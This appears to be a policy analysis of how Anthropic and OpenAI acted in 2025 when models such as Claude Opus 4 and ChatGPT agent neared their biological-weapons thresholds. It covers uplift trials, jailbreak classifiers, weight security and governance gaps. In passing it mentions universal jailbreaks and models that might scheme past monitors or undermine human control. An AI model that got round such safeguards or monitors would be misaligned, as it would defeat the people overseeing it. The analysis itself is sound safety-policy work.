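# How AI developers acted when their models first reached declared capability thresholds

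## What the safety frameworks promised by spring 2025

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy for how it will test its strongest models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. These are capabilities that could lead to mass harm: helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, carrying out serious cyberattacks, or automating AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, had their own by the following year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recounts that 16 developers pledged at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one by November 2025,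 more than half of them that year.

The companies wrote these frameworks themselves and can change them. Anthropic replaced its spring 2025 text with version 3.0 in February 2026 and had issued four more versions by July. A fair judgement of any decision therefore starts from the text in force when the decision was made.

### How an if-then commitment works

The core of a safety framework is the if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if necessary. This requires the developer to describe the capability, test for it, and say beforehand how it must respond to a positive result.

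In the Carnegie Endowment's example, a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Both conditions are necessary because users can often get around a model's refusals with certain patterns of dialogue, called jailbreaks, and anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals altogether. A developer that cannot meet the conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

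The hard part is testing how much a model would help someone build a weapon. An ideal test would recruit capable people with no relevant training, give the model to half of them, and compare how many in each group managed to build and release a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can approximate it, for example with laboratory tasks on a harmless organism, but such studies are slow and expensive. In 2024 most testers instead used tasks that are strictly easier than building and releasing a weapon, such as answering questions about chemistry and biology.

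A model that does badly on an easy test is unlikely to be able to coach someone through making a weapon, but a good score doesn't prove that it can. It only means the test can no longer rule the capability out. Using an easy test deliberately leaves a buffer, because the developer acts when the capability looks near, before it is plainly there.

### Why the first crossings matter

As long as models failed tests for dangerous capabilities, developers could defend a release with an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks those capabilities, whatever its safeguards. If a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, jailbreaking or stealing it hardly raises the risk that someone will build one.

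OpenAI openly relied on the argument. "Until now, our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to deploy, the company wrote in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. It said its most advanced models were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could. The accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), concluded that safety would "increasingly depend" on having the right safeguards.

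The other two companies also planned to argue first that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) (RSP), the company would routinely write an affirmative case that a model remained sufficiently far from each capability threshold. To address the risk that models might undermine human control, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) (FSF) proposed arguing that they were incapable of it, then turning to automated monitoring once that argument failed.

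Once a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer must also show that refusals withstand deliberate attempts to break them, that monitoring catches the people who succeed, and that nobody can steal the weights. This evidence is easier to overturn than a model's failure on a capability test, because attackers adapt. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research in which attacks tailored to each layer of protection got through several layers.

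The frameworks require little beyond running tests until a model first crosses a threshold, when following them becomes a burden for the developer. There was reason to doubt that developers would then keep their promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* summarises a study which found that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly and had done worst on securing model weights.

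### Three sets of promises

Version 2.0 of Google's safety framework dates from 4 February 2025, and version 2 of OpenAI's from 15 April. Anthropic's version 2.2 took effect on 14 May. Anthropic kept the thresholds it had set in version 2.1 on 31 March but narrowed its duty to guard against insiders.

The companies set roughly similar thresholds for biology. Anthropic's threshold, CBRN-3, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy CBRN weapons. OpenAI's is meaningful help to "novice" actors in creating known biological or chemical threats. Google's, which it calls a critical capability level (CCL), is significant help to a low-resourced actor that substantially increases the actor's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. But each company measures the help against a different baseline. Anthropic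 compares the model with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools available in 2021, and Google with the absence of any generative AI. The same model could therefore, in principle, cross one company's threshold but not another's.

Cybersecurity shows a wider gap. OpenAI and Google had thresholds for it, whereas Anthropic had none and promised only to keep assessing the risk.

In the table, ASL-3 stands for AI Safety Level 3, the protections Anthropic required above its baseline, ASL-2. High and Critical are OpenAI's two thresholds. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is an internal group of OpenAI leaders.

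| | Anthropic, RSP 2.2 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Google, FSF 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Anthropic cannot show that the model is sufficiently far below a threshold. It then acts as if the model had passed it. | The SAG determines that the model has reached High or Critical, on the basis of test scores and wider judgement. | The model reaches an alert threshold, a test result that warns of a possible CCL before the next round of tests. |
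| What must be in place, and before which step | For CBRN-3, ASL-3 protections before deployment, and ASL-3 security before training models of equal or greater capability. Interim measures may stand in if they give the same assurance. | For High, sufficient safeguards before deployment and security controls during development. For Critical, sufficient safeguards during development as well. | At an alert, a response plan. At a CCL, safeguards and a safety case (a reasoned argument that they reduce the risk enough) before general availability. |
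| What the company documents | A Capability Report, and a Safeguards Report for each required safeguard | A Capabilities Report, a Safeguards Report, and the SAG's decision and reasoning | The response plan, and a safety case covering each CCL reached |
| What it publishes | Summaries of both reports when it deploys a model | For major deployments, the scope and results of testing and the reasons for deploying; above High, information on safeguards as well. It may redact. | No public report on individual models. Google aims to inform governments if a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. |
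| Who decides | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead | The CEO or a delegate, after the SAG's recommendation. The board may reverse the decision. | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council |
| What outside review it promises | Expert input into its assessments, and a third-party review of procedure about once a year | Third-party testing of capabilities and safeguards, if OpenAI thinks it warranted and testers are available | Google "may" use external evaluators, and consults outside experts "as needed" |

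The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an external body that receives the reports and advises on changes to the policy.

The promises were still incomplete for the highest capability levels. Anthropic expected its next CBRN threshold to require ASL-4 protections, which it had not yet written. OpenAI had not specified safeguards for models that reached its Critical level, and promised to halt further development of any such model until it had. Google listed as future work how it would handle models that could scheme in ways a monitor would miss.

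Each company also reserved the right to relax its commitments if competitors did not match them. OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic reserved a similar option and coupled it with a promise to press the US government for regulation. Google made the broadest reservation, saying that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

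### From test score to decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's procedure applies to any deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. This includes every frontier model meant for outside users, internal-only agents that are a substantial advance, and older models deployed on new terms, for example when OpenAI releases their weights.

Each such model first goes through automated tests, which OpenAI calls Scalable Evaluations. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds for these tests in advance, and a score that meets them suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. To approximate what a capable attacker could get out of the model, testers use its strongest settings, the best supporting software they have, and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since better techniques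 may extract more later. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent.

OpenAI's staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the SAG. The SAG can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which gathers evidence that takes more time and resources, such as laboratory studies or red-teaming (specialists trying to draw out harmful behaviour). The SAG considers the preset scores but is not bound by them. OpenAI wants a "holistic judgment" that also weighs how sound the tests were, so the SAG can find that a model with modest scores has crossed the threshold, or discount high scores.

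If the SAG finds that a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI writes a Safeguards Report on whether the safeguards are good enough. The report should list the ways severe harm could occur, match each with safeguards and security controls, give evidence of how well these work, and assess the remaining risk. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For misuse, OpenAI can argue that users cannot extract the capability, that monitors will stop them before the harm grows too large, or that only trustworthy people have access. It must argue separately about harm that a model might cause on its own initiative. OpenAI itself chooses the measure of success for each safeguard, and it describes its long appendix of examples as illustrative.

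The SAG then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and recommends deployment, further evaluation or stronger protection. The phrase has no numerical definition. These frameworks usually set no numerical limit on risk, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes, which sets them apart from risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's leadership (the CEO or a delegate) makes the final decision. It can accept the remaining risk, reject the SAG's advice or act without it, so the SAG cannot "filibuster", in OpenAI's words. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision, but OpenAI does not require the board's approval before a release.

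*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), an outside analysis, concludes that OpenAI requests evaluations but does not require them, and that its CEO can deploy dangerous capabilities unilaterally. The analysis is right about the CEO, although the board can reverse the CEO's decisions. It overstates the point about evaluations, because OpenAI states without qualification that every covered model undergoes the automated tests. It also objects to the deployment of models with "Medium" capabilities, a level that OpenAI had dropped from version 2. A more basic problem is that the framework gives nobody outside OpenAI a way to enforce it.

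The frameworks make weaker promises about outside review. OpenAI will have third parties evaluate a model's capabilities if it deems that the deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Anthropic's promise of a yearly review is firmer, but the review covers procedure, not the quality of the safeguards. These qualifiers affect whether outsiders can identify a breach. Anyone could see that OpenAI had broken its promise if it released a High model and published nothing about its safeguards, but it could skip outside testing by judging that none was feasible, and nobody else could check that judgment.

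OpenAI's two documents of April 2025 differ slightly on when it will publish its findings. In the announcement, OpenAI says it will continue to publish them "with each frontier model release", but in the framework it refers to "major deployments".

### How to judge a crossing

This report uses three tests to compare what different companies did. The documentation test is whether the developer produced the documents its framework called for and published what it had said it would. Outsiders can easily check the published material, which normally appears in a system card or model card, the report that a developer issues with a model. They cannot see most of the internal reports.

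Safeguards were on time if they were in place before the step they guard, which varies by company and capability level. For OpenAI, that step is development at the Critical level and usually deployment at the High level. Anthropic's security standard must also be in place before further training. Google requires its safety case before general availability, which it defines as public release for production use without significant restrictions, so a limited preview can come earlier. Release dates are public, but the company's own statement is often the only evidence of when a security control began to work.

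The review test covers who checked the decision and whether they could still have changed it. This test has the least public evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes outside assessments of compliance as limited so far, because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and no standardised external audits exist. A company could pass all three tests with safeguards that attackers later defeat, since the tests compare conduct with promises and do not measure how well the safeguards work.

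The frameworks are easiest to apply when a developer says plainly that its model has reached a threshold. According to the same report, several developers in 2025 announced only that a model had set off an early warning or that they could not rule out a crossing, and they added safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic had provided for this case in its RSP, which warns that there may be a long period in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk to its satisfaction. OpenAI's procedure calls for a deep dive when there is doubt, but OpenAI also commits to starting work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold.

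Acting on doubt is sensible when the available tests can rule out a dangerous capability but cannot confirm it. Waiting for proof of the full capability would come close to waiting for someone to build the weapon. But "cannot rule out" is harder for outsiders to judge than a finding that a model has crossed a threshold, which they can check against the threshold's definition and the test results. "Cannot rule out" is a claim about the developer's confidence, and whether a developer makes it depends on how much doubt it will tolerate. None of the three companies had published a figure for that, so an outsider could not tell whether the phrase came from a cautious company describing a harmless model or a lax one whose models had crossed the threshold a generation earlier.

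It helps to know which tests the model passed, by what margin, and what result would have let the company rule the capability out. Anthropic had promised to describe, "where possible", the results that would indicate a model was no longer safe to store under the company's baseline protections.

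## May 2025: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections

In May 2025, Anthropic released two models together, Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. It put Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Standard, the protections its policy prescribed at the CBRN-3 threshold, and kept Sonnet 4 at the ASL-2 baseline. Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but did not say that it had.

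Anthropic had started preparing after it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that this model was far enough below the capability threshold for ASL-2 protections to be sufficient, but had improved on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. Anthropic expected its next models to come near the threshold or cross it, so it decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next top model even if it had not yet found that the model needed them. It wanted the protections working before they were required, and it expected the first version to need debugging.

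The design dated from October 2024, when Anthropic published a non-binding plan with four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring after the fact, and a procedure for finding and patching jailbreaks. All four were in place when Anthropic released Opus 4.

### The evidence on biological weapons

In the appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic adds to its definition of CBRN-3 that the would-be attackers have funding and up to a year, but no initial specialist expertise. It concedes that the comparison with the online resources of 2023 is hard in practice and that it was unsure where to set the threshold. Its staff work from a confidential list of worrying capabilities, so outsiders cannot check a model against the working definition.

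Most of the tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models were rule-out tests, which can show that a model lacks a capability but not that it has one. Rule-in tests can confirm a capability, but they are harder to run because they typically need human participants.

Anthropic ran one trial with people. It hired participants through two contractors, put them in groups of 8 to 10, and gave them up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

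The control group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic calculates uplift by dividing a group's score by the control group's, which gives 2.53 times for Opus 4. The table lists this result with the other main tests for the ASL-3 decision.

| Test | Line Anthropic had set | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Up to 2.8× is acceptable; 5× or more adds significant risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
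| Long virology task 1, done by the model alone | Below 50% rules the capability out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions on bioweapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | A workable design for at least one pathogen that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |
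| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Three of four | Near human level |

In the trial, Opus 4's uplift was below the 2.8× line, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic still judged the result too close to rule out the capability. That was sensible with groups this small. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have given an uplift of 2.86×, above the line.

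The trial could not have shown a 5× uplift, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4×. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a rise of 0.8 in the raw score, was also impossible to meet, because the largest possible rise was 0.75. The trial could therefore show that a model was below the threshold or leave the question open, but it could not have shown that Opus 4 had crossed it.

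The first virology task came closer to a positive finding. It tested whether a model could work through the design and laboratory protocols for acquiring a virus, counting the best of five attempts. Opus 4 scored above the level Anthropic had set for ruling the capability in. Anthropic wrote that the virology results increased its concern, but did not explain why that score didn't settle whether Opus 4 had the capability. One good explanation is that the task covers only some of the steps in developing a weapon. Deloitte's specialists, who questioned the models over three days, found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some steps but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

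Sonnet 4 was arguably the harder decision. Both its virology scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic had said a model needed further evaluation. The company cleared the model based mainly on the uplift trial and Deloitte's red-teaming, although the trial had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable. Anthropic planned more tests but did not expect them to change its decision.

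Some of the other tests were no longer informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the experts on the virology questions with images, and Anthropic considered its human-graded questions on bioweapons unreliable. It was also unsure how far uplift on a written plan carries over to a laboratory, where practical skill may matter more than knowledge. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), prompted by the Opus 4 decision, examined that question in June. Anthropic still had more evidence from human subjects than its rivals did. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), a July comparison of seven developers, lists one human uplift trial for Anthropic and none for the other six, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

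### Was the activation optional?

Anthropic's description of the activation makes it sound voluntary. The company called it "precautionary" and wrote in its launch announcement that its policy "allows us to err on the side of caution" by using a higher standard than it was sure the model needed.

The policy was stricter than that. Earlier in the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledges that it must apply the higher standard if it has "not yet determined" that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. Anthropic said it had not made that determination for Opus 4, so its policy required it to apply ASL-3 protections on the day of release.

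Anthropic has some grounds for its choice of word. It decided to build the protections before it had the final test results, when nothing yet required it to. It also wrote, in the policy's footnote on models it cannot clear, that it would "thus choose to implement" the safeguards, which suggests discretion. But the policy's main text did not allow Anthropic to release Opus 4 under ASL-2. Its alternatives were to delay the release until it had finished testing or to use interim measures that gave the same assurance.

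The wording matters because Anthropic had promised to notify the US government "if a model requires stronger protections than the ASL-2 Standard", and it is unclear whether that promise applies if the protections are optional. Anthropic also said that it might remove the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not surpassed the threshold. Its policy set a stricter condition, that the model be sufficiently far below the threshold.

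Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, spoke more plainly to TIME magazine. Obsolete's launch-day newsletter article, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, reports that he said someone could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

Anthropic does not appear to have determined afterwards whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card Addendum*, which covers an updated version of the model, includes some additional automated ASL-3 tests alongside tests to rule out ASL-4. In a later account of its work on biological risk, Anthropic still described the activation as precautionary. The company's public log of changes to the policy, which runs to May 2026, contains no answer either. By then, version 3.0 of the policy had replaced the version under which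 the question arose.

### How the deployment safeguards work

Anthropic designed its safeguards against an attacker with little training who needs help with many difficult steps over a long period. Such a person gains little from a single widely available fact, like the formula of a nerve agent, so Anthropic does not aim to block such facts. The main danger is a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats the safeguards across many questions.

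The first new barrier is a set of classifiers, separate language models that read what the user sends and what Opus 4 writes, and block harmful material as it appears. Anthropic first wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into prohibited, permissible but sensitive, and clearly harmless. It then generated artificial examples of each and used them to train the classifiers to block the prohibited uses and allow the rest.

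In tests with plainly harmful requests, Opus 4 had answered some biology questions it should have refused. The new safeguards blocked every harmful answer when Anthropic reran the biology questions. But skilled attackers in the company's bug bounty and other red-teaming found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic says it identified effective fixes for them.

Anthropic also looks for attacks that get past the classifiers. Offline monitors examine conversations afterwards, with more time and computing power. This makes them more accurate, but they cannot stop an answer that a user has already received. Its bug bounty programme pays outside researchers who find universal jailbreaks. Anthropic ran a first round before launch, with the classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then moved the programme to Opus 4. Anthropic also employs firms that watch public forums and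 black markets for jailbreaks.

When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it has a language model write many variants and trains a classifier on them. It aims to do this within days to weeks, depending on severity. In its research, the method worked well against close variants of a known attack but less well against unfamiliar ones.

Some legitimate scientists need answers that the classifiers would block. Anthropic can exempt organisations it has an established relationship with, after checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its usage rules. It keeps monitoring them and can switch the classifiers back on.

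The ASL-3 Deployment Standard has seven criteria. Anthropic matches its measures to them as follows; the last column adds the main limit of each.

| Criterion | Anthropic's measures | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Map the ways an attacker could misuse the model | Consultation with biosecurity experts | Anthropic keeps the details confidential |
| Build several layers of defence | Classifiers, offline monitoring, bug bounty, threat intelligence | Of these, only the classifiers can stop an answer in time |
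| Show by red-teaming that attackers are highly unlikely to get serious help consistently | Tests during research and before launch, bug bounty | The policy sets no pass mark |
| Fix breaches quickly | Retraining classifiers on variants of an attack | Fixes can take weeks |
| Say beforehand what evidence would show that the risk is acceptable, and review it | Offline monitoring, bug bounty, threat intelligence | The activation report gives no figure for acceptable risk |
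| Control access for trusted users | Vetting and targeted exemptions | Anthropic decides whom to trust |
| Protect the model on partners' platforms | The same classifiers and access rules everywhere | Monitoring and rapid response differ in technical detail |

Anthropic makes its fuller argument that these measures suffice in a separate Deployment Safeguards Report. The standard requires robustness to "persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Only attacks on the finished system can show whether it is that robust, since a list of measures can show at most that Anthropic addressed every criterion.

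### A CBRN threshold with biological classifiers

The threshold covers all CBRN weapons, but the first classifiers covered only biological ones. Anthropic discloses this in a footnote to its activation report and adds that it was considering extending the classifiers to some other CBRN threats. In the launch announcement, Anthropic gives a different impression by describing classifiers that block "a narrow class of harmful CBRN information".

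Anthropic could defend limiting its classifiers to biology. Its evidence that Opus 4 might be dangerous came from that field, and it gives priority to the weapons with the largest consequences, above all those that could start a pandemic. If biology is the only field in which Anthropic could not rule out danger, it needed classifiers only for biology.

Outsiders cannot confirm that the other fields were clear. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which gives it only high-level measures and guidance. Anthropic does not publish those results.

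Anthropic nevertheless claimed that its measures were robust to persistent attempts to misuse the model's CBRN-related capabilities in general. It mentioned "some mitigations" for chemical weapons but did not specify them. The published evidence supports the claim much better for biological weapons than for chemical, radiological or nuclear ones.

### Protecting the weights

The ASL-3 Security Standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers include criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and state hackers who attack many targets indiscriminately. The standard does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic.

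Anthropic says it introduced more than 100 new controls. An employee who wants access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Staff computers run only approved software. Changes to important code need a cryptographic signature and sometimes extra reviewers.

Limits on outbound data are less common, and the October 2024 plan had not mentioned them. The weights of a large model are very large files, so limiting how fast data can leave the network makes them slow to steal, and the unusual traffic may reveal the theft. In May 2025 Anthropic called this control preliminary and expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult.

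Under the standard, roughly 5 to 10% of employees are expected to work on security. Anthropic reported 5.2%, including people in "security-adjacent" roles.

The ASL-3 standard requires Anthropic only to "develop plans" for audits and for sharing the findings with management. Under the standard, those audits should include independent checks of the risk assessment, sampling to see whether the controls work in practice, and attacks by expert testers. Anthropic reports that outside auditors examined its initial ASL-3 design and suggested important improvements. It also holds four general security and AI-management certifications that required audits, and it promises further outside reviews. It does not name the auditors of the ASL-3 design or publish their findings, and it reports no completed outside audit of how well the finished controls worked. Its list of future work includes "resolving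 and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some controls had gaps at launch.

Anthropic had also narrowed the standard about a week before the launch. Until 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only one group of insiders, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excludes all "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The standard still covers employees without such access, who are least able to steal the weights. Anthropic called the change a minor revision in its public log.

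Anthropic's reasoning in the changelog is that CBRN-3 concerns large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It also reasons that employees add little to the risk because few of them could steal the weights. The argument about numbers is fair, but a single employee could leak the model to everyone. Anthropic itself warns in the activation report that stolen weights would give attackers the "persistent and unfettered access" at the centre of its concerns.

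Two-party approval makes theft by an insider harder, and Anthropic said it would keep improving its protection against sophisticated insiders. The policy text in force on release day did not require it to have finished that work. No public evidence shows whether Anthropic could have met the earlier text.

### The dropped promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy, in September 2023, to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". An article in Obsolete accused the company of quietly abandoning this promise. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show in advance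 that a model was approaching ASL-4.

Obsolete is right on the main point, and the change came later than the spokesperson's answer implied. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) took effect on 31 March 2025, less than two months before the launch of Opus 4. In that version's changelog entry, Anthropic said it had "decided not to maintain" a commitment to define evaluations for the next level by the time it developed models at the current one. It argued that capability thresholds do not fall into neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

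"Quietly" is also fair. Anthropic disclosed the change in the changelog, but in the shorter summary on its website, it mentioned the new promise and left out the one it replaced.

The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, saying that the board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Obsolete doubted that the Trust constrained the company much. According to TIME, the Trust was due to appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 the company's website listed only four directors in all.

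The missing evaluations mattered for Opus 4, because Anthropic could release it under ASL-3 only after ruling out the need for ASL-4. The relevant threshold, CBRN-4, is substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic tested for it in three ways:

- On questions about engineering harmless organisms in unusual ways, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, against 0.41 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The test had no clear pass mark.
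- On six computational biology tasks, all the models tested fell clearly below the rule-out line on four.
- One biosecurity expert questioned Opus 4 over two days. The expert found some uplift in at least one place but no overall advance on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Much of this evidence compares Opus 4 with its predecessor. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of a "frog-boiling effect", in which models pass a threshold unnoticed through a series of small steps, so it gave the engineering questions little weight. Anthropic would have had a firmer standard if it had set warning signs in advance. The conclusion still looks plausible, since Opus 4 often failed at the far easier ASL-3 tasks, but Anthropic based it on tests it was still learning to interpret.

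### Who checked the decision

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested the models and wrote the Capability Report. The report included the highest score that any version of the model had reached during training, in case the final version happened to test badly. A separate internal group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, reviewed and criticised the report. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also received the report.

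Outsiders had a smaller role. They could inform the decision, but the policy gave them no power to stop the release. Anthropic consulted external experts on the final results. The US and UK institutes tested Opus 4 for CBRN, cyber and autonomy risks before release, and Anthropic said they would also receive a minimally redacted copy of the Capability Report. Anthropic did not publish the institutes' findings.

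Anthropic published most of what it had promised. The system card summarises the capability evidence and, for most tests, gives the score that would have caused concern. Anthropic withheld some CBRN thresholds and results because it considered them too sensitive. It also published its account of the safeguards at launch, and the classifiers were running when users first got access. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that the security controls were working by then.

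The company had admitted to breaking its policy before. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four shortfalls:

- It had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
- Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
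- In one field, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that none of these posed more than minimal risk. It began tracking the missing techniques systematically but dealt with the other three largely by changing the rules. It extended the deadline from three months to six, clarified the ambiguous passage, and replaced the fixed safety margin with a more general requirement.

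Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, but the reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves releases. Complaints about the officer's conduct go to members of the board. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised reporting policy with more channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

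## July and August 2025: OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High in biology

On 17 July 2025, two months after Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, OpenAI made a similar decision when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on the web. It was the first release OpenAI had treated as High in the biological and chemical category. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and that it was acting as a precaution.

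ChatGPT agent belongs to the same family as o3, the reasoning model OpenAI had released in April. It combined two earlier products, deep research, which searches many sources and writes reports, and Operator, which uses a web browser for the user. It could also run code and read a user's files in services such as Google Drive. These tools mattered more to the biology decision than any gain in the model's knowledge, which the tests barely detected.

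### The threshold and the June warning

OpenAI rates a model High in this category if it could meaningfully help novices create known threats. It counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, and its concern is more frequent terrorism with known agents. A model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent would be Critical.

The definition of High doesn't specify what share of novices a model must enable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April text, points out that the definition could mean 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. Two careful readers could therefore agree on every test result but disagree about whether a model is High.

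A month before it first treated a model as High in biology, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), dated 18 June, that it expected upcoming models to reach that level. It placed o3 below the threshold but had already added early versions of the new safeguards to o3 and other current models. It acknowledged that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people make bioweapons, and argued that it would be wrong to wait for an attack before deciding how much protection was enough. The board's Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the approach. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), an OpenAI official said of the safeguards, "We basically need, like, near perfection."

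### Scores close to o3's

OpenAI ran most of its biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of ChatGPT agent, which it had trained not to refuse requests. The table compares the main results with o3's.

| Test | Design | ChatGPT agent | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on making a weapon | Written answers on five stages, from idea to release | Above 20% at every stage | Above 20% at every stage |
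| Virology problems with images | 350 unpublished questions; the human average is 40% | Above 40%, but no better than earlier models | Above 40% |
| Faulty laboratory protocols | 108 short-answer questions; the median expert scores 42% | Below 42%, but the best of the models | Below 42% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | Multiple choice; a strong expert scores 63%, a consensus of experts 80% | Between 63% and 80% | Between 63% and 80% |
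| World-Class Biology | Ten questions that depend on searching the literature | 4 correct | 1.5 correct on average |

These comparisons are fragile. In April OpenAI reported that o3 with browsing scored 43% on the protocol test, one point above the median expert. In July it reported a lower figure because it had since removed more cases in which the model could have found the answers online. On the virology test, even GPT-4o, a much older model, beat the human average, so passing it no longer distinguished new models from old ones.

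The World-Class Biology questions came from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested the model for OpenAI. Its staff picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, to see whether the agent could answer more of them. Choosing questions this way helps reveal new abilities, but it makes the results a poor overall comparison of the two models. On 15 hard virology questions chosen the same way, the agent failed just as o3 did. During two further tests, the product apparently changed and began answering after a single short step, and its scores fell below o3's.

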